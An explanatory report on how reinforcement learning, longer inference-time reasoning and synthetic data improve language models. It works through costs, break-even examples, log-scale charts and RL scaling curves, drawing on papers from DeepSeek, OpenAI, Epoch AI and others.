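# Reinforcement learning, inference-time reasoning and synthetic data: what each costs and where each stops improving AI models

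## What are the three routes to a better model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a letter, a computer program or the solution of an equation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek work this way.

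For years, developers improved their models mostly by making them bigger and training them on more text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from work done after this initial training. A developer can train the model further by trial and error (reinforcement learning, or RL), let the finished model work longer on each question (inference-time scaling), or train the next model on text that an earlier one wrote (synthetic data).

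### From raw text to an answer

A model stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the nodes of its neural network influence one another. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, gives the weights their values. The network predicts the next token of existing text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. According to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of text, and laboratories gather ten to twenty times more than they use.

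The Chinese company DeepSeek has published an unusually full account of one such model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which about 49 billion are used to process any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. This produced a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to talk to because it only continues text. Lambert gives an example from another family of models. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a base model supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A model that had been trained further answered the implied question, added the dates of Bush's two terms, and stopped.

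That further training is post-training. It usually begins with worked examples for the model to imitate and goes on to RL. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of several fields, among them mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trained a single model to match the outputs of more than ten of these specialists. (Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.)

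After that, the weights stay fixed, even when the model runs to answer a question, which engineers call inference. Current models typically write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer.

### One equation, three ways to spend money on it

Consider a competition problem that DeepSeek's researchers printed in an earlier paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a number $a$ greater than 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of

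$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x\ ?$$

The obvious approach is to square both sides twice, which gives $x^4-2ax^2-x+a^2-a=0$. This has four real roots, but only $(\sqrt{4a-3}-1)/2$ solves the original equation, because squaring can introduce false solutions. Anyone who overlooks this will add all four roots and wrongly answer 0. Finding the correct root takes some care, but checking it is easy. For $a=3$ the formula gives 1, and $\sqrt{3-\sqrt{4}}$ is also 1.

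RL exploits that gap between finding and checking. The developer has the model attempt the problem many times over (each complete attempt is a rollout), and a verifier, here a short program, compares each final answer with the known one. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from base model to RL with no worked examples in between. The verifier ignored the reasoning and looked only at the answer. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group,

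$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this arithmetic leaves out.) Suppose four attempts out of sixteen succeed. Each of the four then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the algorithm shifts the weights to make the text of the successes likelier and that of the failures less likely. If all sixteen attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. For this reason Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, treat difficulty as a relation between a problem and a particular model: the same equation can be out of reach for one, useful to another and stale for a third.

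DeepSeek repeated the step 10,400 times with 32 questions each, for a total of more than five million attempts. The model's answers grew longer during training, though DeepSeek had not asked for longer answers. In one attempt at the equation above, the model reached the quartic by squaring, broke off with "Wait, wait", and started again from the beginning.

Verifiers take other forms in other fields. Code can be run against a set of tests, and a proof checker can check a formal proof. Where no mechanical test exists, as with an essay, DeepSeek had V4 itself grade attempts against written criteria. Li and colleagues point out that even simple, rule-based verifiers sometimes reject equivalent answers. This might easily happen with the equation, since $\sqrt{a-3/4}-1/2$ is the same answer written differently.

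Inference-time scaling leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses more computation to answer each question. With a longer chain of thought, the model can try $a=3$, find that 0 does not work, and go back. The operator can also collect dozens of separate attempts and take the most common answer, or have several copies of the model work together. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has three settings for inference-time scaling. On the February 2026 round of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, it solved 31.7% of problems without a chain of thought, 94.0% with one, and 95.2% at maximum effort. On Apex, a much harder set, the figures were 0.4%, 27.4% and 38.3%. The extra tokens do not explain all of these gains, because DeepSeek also used different RL settings to train the model for each level of effort.

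With synthetic data, the developer asks an existing model for worked solutions to the equation, discards those that end in 0 or another wrong answer, and trains a new model to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pretraining. The new model learns from every step of the solution, whereas RL would have scored only the final answer. DeepSeek used R1's solutions to train several smaller models this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites work in which about a thousand examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. According to Li and colleagues, a student model can also learn how its teacher formats text, uses tools and decides when to stop. Developers also use synthetic text in pretraining, partly because the supply of human writing is limited.

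The routes overlap in practice. RL consists largely of inference, since the model has to generate those five million attempts, and the best synthetic solutions tend to come from models that have already been through RL. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written several analyses of these trends, offers a workable distinction between RL and inference. *How Well Does RL Scale?* describes more RL as training the model in better reasoning techniques and more inference as letting it think for longer. His earlier essay for Forethought, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), compares this to an employer's choice between paying for more years of training and giving staff more time for each task.

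### How to read the numbers

The compute used in all three routes is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number a computer uses for fractions. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.) As a rough rule, training takes six operations per active weight per token, and generating text takes two. By that rule, the pretraining of V4-Pro took about $10^{25}$ operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, while each token it writes takes about $10^{11}$. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text, so it underestimates the compute used by very long chains of thought.

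Quantities this far apart do not fit on an ordinary chart. Researchers therefore draw compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the amount by a fixed factor, usually ten. A straight line on such a chart means

$$\text{score}=\alpha+\beta\log_{10}(\text{compute}),$$

so that every tenfold increase buys the same $\beta$ points. Say $\beta$ is 10. Climbing from 20% to 80% then takes six steps, or a million times the compute, and the last of those steps adds nine times as much as everything before it put together. Newcomers often see a straight line and think of steady progress at a steady price. Forethought's essay is largely a warning against this. The price of steady progress on such a chart rises exponentially.

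The line of score against compute also cannot stay straight, because no model can score above 100%. Most of these curves are stretched S-shapes that look straight between about 20% and 80%. A new method can improve the curve in three ways. It can shift the curve left, so that the same score takes a constant factor less compute. It can also make the slope steeper or raise the ceiling, which is the score the method approaches but never passes however much compute it gets. Both are worth more than a shift to the left. A single score cannot distinguish the three, and Li and colleagues list treating a higher score as proof of a better model among the field's common traps.

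Scores also depend on how many tries the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt, and pass@k the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a given problem and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in a hundred. If $p$ is zero, more attempts don't help. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is right, even if nobody could tell which one. This hardly matters when a verifier can check the answers, but without one, some of the gain is lost because the wrong answer is sometimes chosen.

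OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, the company's first reasoning model, reports results for a version that OpenAI tuned for programming and tested on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics problems. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, the model scored 213 points when software picked the most promising candidate solutions, against an average of 156 when they were picked at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no picking, it scored 362, above the gold-medal line.

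### From o1 to the agents of 2026

RL was part of post-training well before o1. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, in which people compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and RL steered the main model towards answers that people would like. This mainly changed the style of the model's answers. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with RL to reason. The announcement included two charts, one showing o1's accuracy rising with the compute spent on RL and the other showing it rising with the compute spent on each question. Both had logarithmic axes and no numbers along the bottom. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o had averaged 12%. OpenAI reported 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem,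 83% when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring function picked from 1,000.

DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, this time with a published method and downloadable models. During RL, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting among 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. Lambert and Timbers say large-scale RL became central to the training recipe with R1. All of these scores are now dated, but R1-Zero's remain useful because DeepSeek published the method behind them.

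By then developers were turning models into agents, which work through long tasks by running code, searching the web and reading the results before deciding what to do next. In 2026 RL training moved on to such tasks too. In November METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Earlier that year the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had cited an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months.

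AI models have moved from contest mathematics to open problems. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The work took 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest…* (2026). Nobody could have bought that much inference-time scaling in 2024. As with the equation with the square roots, there was a reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

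### When is it paid for, what is kept, and what stops it?

One difference between the three routes is when the money is spent. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data are mostly fixed costs, which the developer pays before release, while longer reasoning is a running cost incurred with every question.

RL and inference-time reasoning also differ in whether their gains last. RL changes the model's weights, so every later user benefits. A model that spends thousands of tokens at inference time finding the one true root of the equation doesn't store the result in its weights, so it has to find the root again for the next person who asks.

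The hardest question is why each route stops improving the model. RL may stall because the model fails a problem on all sixteen attempts, or because the verifier rewards the wrong thing. In inference-time reasoning, a long chain of thought can continue past a right answer and end on a wrong one. With synthetic data, a model that learns from another model's solutions may also learn that model's mistakes.

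## How does the cost of each route grow, and where is the gain kept?

A rough formula for what a model costs over its working life is

$$C = F + Q\,t\,p + \frac{S}{m}.$$

Here $F$ is the fixed cost of training, $Q$ the number of questions people ask, $t$ the number of tokens the model writes per question, and $p$ the price of a token. $S$ is the cost of making a set of training data, and $m$ is the number of models that train on it.

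RL adds to $F$, longer reasoning to $t$, and synthetic data to $S$. A data file's cost per model falls each time a developer trains another model on it.

RL tasks belong under $S$ too, because a developer can use them for more than one model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, give a usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task. The compute can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which makes $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. (Mechanize sells RL tasks, and has an interest in persuading buyers not to skimp on them.)

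When each ten-point gain on a test takes ten times the compute of the one before, three gains through RL might, as an illustration, cost the developer $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, each paid once. The same gains through longer reasoning might cost 0.2 cents, 2 cents and 20 cents per question.

### A break-even example

Take the middle step. An RL run costs $10 million and lets the model answer directly where it used to need extra thinking worth $0.02 per question. (These figures are illustrative too. Two cents buys 2,000 tokens at $10 per million.) The run pays for itself after

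$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{\$0.02}=500\text{ million questions}.$$

A laboratory with a billion users, each asking one such question a day, breaks even on the RL run in twelve hours. Over four months, the extra thinking would have cost it $2.4 billion. A laboratory with a thousand users would need nearly 1,400 years to break even at the same rate. Its extra thinking costs only $2,400 over four months, so the RL run would make sense in that time only if it replaced thinking that cost more than about $83 per question. That is a lot for a chatbot but not for a team of agents working on a research problem.

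Both the billion users and the four months are plausible. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) report in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in December 2025, and that GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model only from August to December of that year. They estimate that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit over those months, after spending about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. The comparison is loose, since the profit comes from all of OpenAI's products and some of the research will benefit later models. But it shows that a model has limited time to break even. Sevilla and colleagues call leading models "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", and $Q$ can include only the questions users ask before a better model comes out.

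The example also assumes that RL replaces all the extra thinking. If it replaces half, the break-even point doubles to a billion questions. RL can even make answers longer, as it did with R1-Zero, and then training raises both $F$ and $t$. RL can also make them shorter. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026), a study of RL for translation, compares models that reasoned during RL with models that did not, with both reasoning as they translate about 18,100 sentences. The smaller model wrote 8.1 million tokens if it had reasoned during RL and 19.9 million if it had not. For the larger model, the figures were 6.3 million and 20.7 million. The longer outputs gave slightly worse translations.

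Cheaper tokens would raise the number of questions needed to break even. At a tenth of the price, the same $10 million run would need five billion questions. But the run would also cost less, because generating attempts makes up much of its cost.

A small amount of training can quickly save as much time as it took. *TRACES* (2026) trains a classifier that labels the steps of a model's reasoning, so that software can stop the model early. On two sets of mathematics problems, most versions of the method saved at least as much time during the test as their training had taken.

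### Trading one kind of compute for the other

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*, published in 2023 before there were reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson examined five techniques for reducing one kind of compute by using more of the other. Their rule of thumb was that each technique can cut training or inference compute about tenfold by increasing the other somewhat more than tenfold. For example, training a smaller model on more text could cut the compute per answer about fivefold but would take about sixteen times the training compute.

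The rate depended heavily on whether answers could be checked cheaply. When they could, as in coding or formal proof, a developer could usefully use a million times more compute on repeated attempts and cut training compute by a factor of a thousand. When checking was expensive, extra attempts could cut training compute by at most a factor of ten, using about 28 times the inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to give a range for chains of thought, now the most familiar way to use compute on a question.

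*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the rule on newer models. Models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million tokens, about fourteen times as many. This fits the 2023 estimate, although tokens are an imperfect measure of compute because a smaller model uses less compute per token.

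If the exchange rate between training and inference compute is near one to one, a developer should use about as much compute for training as for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for answering questions. By using 10 units for each instead, it could give users the same quality with about a fifth of the total compute.

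Other exchange rates shift the balance without upsetting it. Suppose $\beta$ factors of ten in training compute can replace $\alpha$ factors of ten in inference compute. Starting from training compute $T$ and inference compute $I$, the combinations that give equal quality are $10^{-\beta s}T$ and $10^{\alpha s}I$, where $s$ measures how far the developer moves from one towards the other. At the cheapest point a small move changes the total by nothing, which requires

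$$\alpha I=\beta T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{T}{T+I}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute a hundredfold, then $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, and training should take two thirds of the total. One side would dwarf the other only if the exchange rate were far more lopsided than any in the 2023 data. OpenAI's 2025 spending is at least compatible with this. By the estimates of Sevilla and colleagues, the company spent about $15 billion on research and development and $8.8 billion on inference, though the research and development figure covers much besides training the models it released.

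The argument breaks down once a developer has used up the available trades, and it takes for granted that the developer knows how much people will use the model. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, make the same assumption openly. The standard advice at the time came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, which recommended about 20 tokens of training text per weight. That advice minimises the cost of training and ignores use. With $N$ weights, the compute over a model's whole life is roughly

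$$6ND_{\text{train}}+2ND_{\text{use}},$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{use}}$ are the numbers of tokens it processes in training and afterwards. Both terms grow with $N$, so a developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model for longer. Someone who wants the quality of a 30-billion-weight Chinchilla-style model, and expects it to process ten trillion tokens in use, can train a 13.6-billion-weight model on 2.84 times the text and save 28% of the total compute.

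Counting operations understates the cost of generating text, because a model writes its tokens one after another, which leaves most of the chip idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach about 50% of their peak speed in training and 1% when generating text. In one of their examples, a 70-billion-weight Chinchilla-style model needs only 1.3% more operations than the most compute-efficient model of the same quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality. In the cost model, $p$ therefore has to be a price in dollars, since a price in operations would make thinking look cheaper than it is.

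They also trained 47 models and found that small ones keep improving on so much text, up to 10,000 tokens per weight for the smallest, but more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts.

Two later papers, *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) and *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025), object that nobody knows a model's lifetime demand before it is trained. They instead study network design, which affects how fast a model of a given size runs.

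Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add repeated attempts to the calculation. They fix one budget for training and another for inference, then choose the number of weights, the amount of training text and the number of attempts together. Halving the number of weights allows twice as many attempts on the same inference budget. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million weights, trained on much more text than usual, reached a pass@k of 49.9%. The best Chinchilla-style model under the same budgets had 455 million weights and reached 27.3%. Their formula gives the small model about 27 attempts and the large one about two.

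That result may not hold for leading models. The largest model tested had fewer than a billion weights, and pass@k assumes a free and perfect verifier. The advantage remained after further training on worked examples, though the recommended amount of extra text fell somewhat.

### Rare and valuable questions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares one more operation of training, which helps with all $Q$ questions the model answers, with one more operation of thinking, which helps with a single question. At the best split of compute between the two, an extra operation of thinking per question must therefore raise accuracy $Q$ times as much as an extra operation of training. Thinking rarely meets this condition when there are a billion questions, but often does when there are ten.

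A developer also has to pay for training before knowing what people will ask, whereas extra thinking is paid for only when a question comes in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are a thousand specialised fields and that RL on the problems of one field costs $100,000. Preparing the model for all of them costs $100 million. If customers ask ten questions in each of only twenty fields, and extra thinking costs $1,000 per question, the thinking costs $200,000 in total. Even a developer who guessed the right twenty fields would have spent $2 million on RL. The example overstates the advantage of thinking a little, because skills learned in one field often help in another.

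This works only if thinking can produce the answer and someone can recognise it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis of picking the best of several answers, finds that extra attempts beat extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. The Navier–Stokes problem was hard, but its answer could be checked. It needed answering only once, so the cost of training for it could not be spread over later uses.

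Villalobos and Atkinson expected in 2023 that companies would keep inference cheap in their public products and reserve expensive inference for internal work or a few customers. The system behind the Navier–Stokes proof was internal, as they predicted, but public models now routinely write long chains of thought.

### What is left afterwards

The routes also leave different things behind once the money is gone.

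| What remains | Further use | What makes it obsolete | How it leaks or sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL: changed weights | Copies cost almost nothing, but the weights fit one base model | A new base model or a better rival | Theft, open release, paid access |
| RL: tasks and verifiers | Training and testing other models | Models that solve the tasks too easily | Vendors sell them, with or without exclusive rights |
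| Extra thinking: nothing, unless someone saves the output | A saved answer serves anyone with the same question | New facts, or a model that answers directly | Customers can keep what they receive |
| Synthetic data: a file | Training many models | A stronger model to generate the data | Copying, sale, or outsiders collecting a model's answers |

RL is less tied to its base model than the table suggests. A developer cannot simply copy the changes to one model's weights into a newly pretrained one, because weights in the same position may serve different functions in the two networks. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (2025) describes small add-on modules that keep working when the developer trains the same base model further, but the method does not extend to a model pretrained from scratch, as in the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3. *Growing and Transferring Pathways for LLM Reinforcement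 Learning* (2026) confines RL to an added module from the start and reports that the module still helps when inserted into another compatible model.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, transfer the lesson and leave the weights behind. They put a small model through RL and compare it with its earlier self. For each possible next token, they compute

$$\Delta=\log p_{\text{after}}-\log p_{\text{before}},$$

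which is positive if RL made the token likelier. A larger model then writes its own attempts, and training shifts its probabilities in the direction of $\Delta$, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began. Subtracting the small model's earlier probabilities matters, because otherwise the larger model would also pick up habits that had nothing to do with RL.

Direct RL on a model with 8 billion weights took 165 hours on eight chips. The transfer took 25 hours, but it relied on an RL run on a 4-billion-weight model that had taken 459. For $n$ larger models, direct RL takes $165n$ hours and transfer takes $459+25n$, so transfer takes less time in total from the fourth model onwards. With a shorter initial run of 193 hours, it takes less time from the second. With the longer run, the larger model scored slightly higher after transfer than after direct RL. Fu and colleagues worked only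 with models from the Qwen family, and when they transferred training in mathematics, coding and following instructions together, the score for following instructions fell from 45.1 to 38.8. So developers can keep gains from RL when they change base models, at least between closely related ones, but each transfer takes additional computation.

Tasks and verifiers can be reused with a new base model without conversion. Barber and Denain report that laboratories use them for RL, benchmarks and generating worked examples. They become less useful as models improve, and one interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. They are the easiest of these assets to buy. A vendor can sell the same task to several laboratories, and charges four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

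Weights are more valuable to steal, but how much a thief or a downloader gains depends on the running cost, $Q\,t\,p$, which they still have to pay. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that rapid growth in the compute used to serve models would make open weights somewhat less important.

A company that sells access to its model also gives rivals a way to collect the model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on them. At two cents each, the price in the break-even example, 16 million exchanges would cost $320,000. The real exchanges may well have been longer and more expensive, but the estimate gives an idea of how little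 a rival can pay to sample the results of another company's fixed costs.

The practice extends well beyond three companies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output. Blocking accounts seems to have moved some of the demand to Google's models. Many Chinese developers turned to them after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

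## How much does reinforcement learning gain from more compute?

The break-even example assumed that a $10 million RL run would improve the model by a known amount. In practice, the gains from RL are large at first and then shrink, and the point where they stop depends on the base model, the training method and the grader.

### One training step and its bill

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) to measure how RL responds to compute. Each training step begins with a group of chips, called generators, running the current model 16 times on each of 48 mathematics problems, for a total of 768 rollouts. A rollout can contain up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 of solution. If the reasoning reaches its limit, software inserts "Okay, time is up" and the model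 has to answer.

A program then scores each answer and subtracts the average score of its group, as in the DeepSeek example. A second set of chips, the trainers, uses the result to change the weights. Every token of a rollout gets the same score, so a mistaken step in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. These errors average out only over many rollouts.

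Generators and trainers work at the same time, so the weights may have changed since the generators wrote a rollout. To correct for this, the trainers multiply each token's contribution by

$$\min\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}}{p_{\text{gen}}},\ \epsilon\right),$$

where $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the token's probability when the generators wrote it, $p_{\text{train}}$ is its probability under the trainers' current weights, and $\epsilon$ is a cap that stops a few tokens from dominating the update.

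A full batch can reach 11 million tokens. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a much larger share of the time because it leaves chips mostly idle. If chips ran at 10% of peak speed during generation and 50% during training, generation would take five eighths of the chip time. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume that RL uses chips at 5% to 20% of peak speed, against 15% to 35% for pretraining. On those assumptions, an operation of RL costs roughly twice as much as one of pretraining.

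DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, used little RL by later standards. Khatri and colleagues report that its RL took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $200,000. They also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, with a similar jump from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it gave the same pretrained model 20 times as much RL as before, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the GPT-4o base model, and so attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to post-training alone.

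Developers also pay for environments, the software in which a model attempts its tasks. Barber and Denain give prices of around $20,000 for a replica of a website and $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as Slack. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been much lower: Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's market analysis, puts Anthropic's purchases for coding and computer use at tens of millions of dollars a year, with growth of three to five times expected into 2026. Even $1 billion would be small beside the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026)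 cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but that sum covers much more than environments.

Checking costs almost nothing when a short program compares two answers. It becomes a real expense when another model has to read every attempt. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, therefore count it separately:

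$$C_{\text{total}}=C_{\text{rollouts}}+C_{\text{updates}}+C_{\text{grading}}.$$

### How much can a pass or fail teach?

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord argues that RL gives a model very little to learn from for the compute it takes. The argument counts bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token of pretraining text can carry at most about 16 bits. Much of the text is predictable, so Ord puts the figure for most of pretraining at about 3. In RL the model writes an entire attempt and then gets a single pass or fail. If the chance of passing is $p$, the result carries on average

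$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, 0.29 when $p$ is 5%, and nothing when the model always passes or always fails.

If an attempt of 10,000 tokens yields one bit of information, that averages 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent's attempt can run to a million tokens, and the amount per token is then lower than in pretraining by a factor on the order of a million.

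The number of bits a model receives in training can be a misleading guide to how much it improves. R1-Zero's training used about five million attempts, which carried at most about five million bits, or less than a megabyte. At Ord's rate, the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4 carried about 100 trillion bits. Yet R1-Zero's five million bits were enough to raise its AIME score about fivefold.

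Ord acknowledges that the count is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that a model may miss much of what pretraining text offers. The count also treats all bits as equal, though whether a solution works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord adds that developers can get more than one bit from a rollout, for instance by giving partial credit.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more elaborate method that gives the model a signal at the exact place where it went wrong, in addition to the score for the whole attempt. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final score. Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at the point of the mistake and records how the reminder changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce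 those probabilities without the reminder.

Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. Pretraining covered every subject people write about, so bigger models gained abilities their developers had not expected. Ord expects fewer such surprises from RL. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support. After RL on mathematics alone, models improved on four other mathematics tests but hardly at all on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Developers can train on more fields. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, and it improved steadily at both. But developers then need tasks and graders for every field they care about.

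### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues describe the return on RL compute with the formula

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R(C)$ is the model's average pass rate on problems held out of training, after RL compute $C$. $R_0$ is its pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling, so $A-R_0$ is the most RL can add. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half that gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

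This example uses $A=0.61$, the ceiling that Khatri and colleagues estimated for their best method, with invented values of $R_0=0.21$, $C_{\text{mid}}=2{,}000$ GPU-hours and $B=1$. The model solves 41% of the problems after 2,000 hours, 51% after 6,000, 57% after 18,000 and 60.2% after 100,000. The last 82,000 hours add about three points. With $B=2$, the model would do worse for the first 2,000 hours but reach 57% after only 6,000, so a method that starts slowly can still turn out to be better.

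To estimate these quantities, the team trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 mathematics problems, going through the set repeatedly. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 other problems from the same collection, with 16 attempts at each. They compared individual design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best into a method called ScaleRL and removed one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. In the longest run, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score at 100,000. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in $A$.

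| Choice | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Little |
| CISPO or GSPO update formula in place of DAPO | Rose by a large margin | CISPO was faster |
| Sending new weights to the generators at once | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the scores | About the same | Little |
| Larger batches | Rose | Slower at first |
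| Reasoning up to 32,000 tokens, from 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's score with a sixth of its RL compute |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the same batch size | About the same | About the same |

The first row follows from how the update works. Generators and trainers run different software, and rounding gives them slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their weights are identical. The ratio $p_{\text{train}}/p_{\text{gen}}$ then corrects for a change in the weights that never happened. Rounding less in the last layer removes most of the discrepancy. The second row concerns tokens whose probability has shifted a lot. DAPO, an older formula, drops these tokens from the update once the shift has gone too far in the intended direction, whereas CISPO limits their influence but keeps them in the update.

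These effects do not simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues removed either the precise arithmetic or CISPO from the finished method, the 8-billion-weight model still reached nearly the same ceiling, though it got there more slowly without CISPO. In a larger model, removing the precise arithmetic hurt performance. Several ingredients seem to protect against the same instabilities, so one can compensate for the loss of another.

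Of the findings on speed, the third row matters most for cost. Some answers take much longer than others, and in a simple setup, chips that finish early wait for the slowest. In the faster setup, the generators start new problems immediately and receive new weights even in the middle of an answer. Lambert puts the resulting increase in throughput at more than fourfold in *How to scale RL* (Interconnects, 2025).

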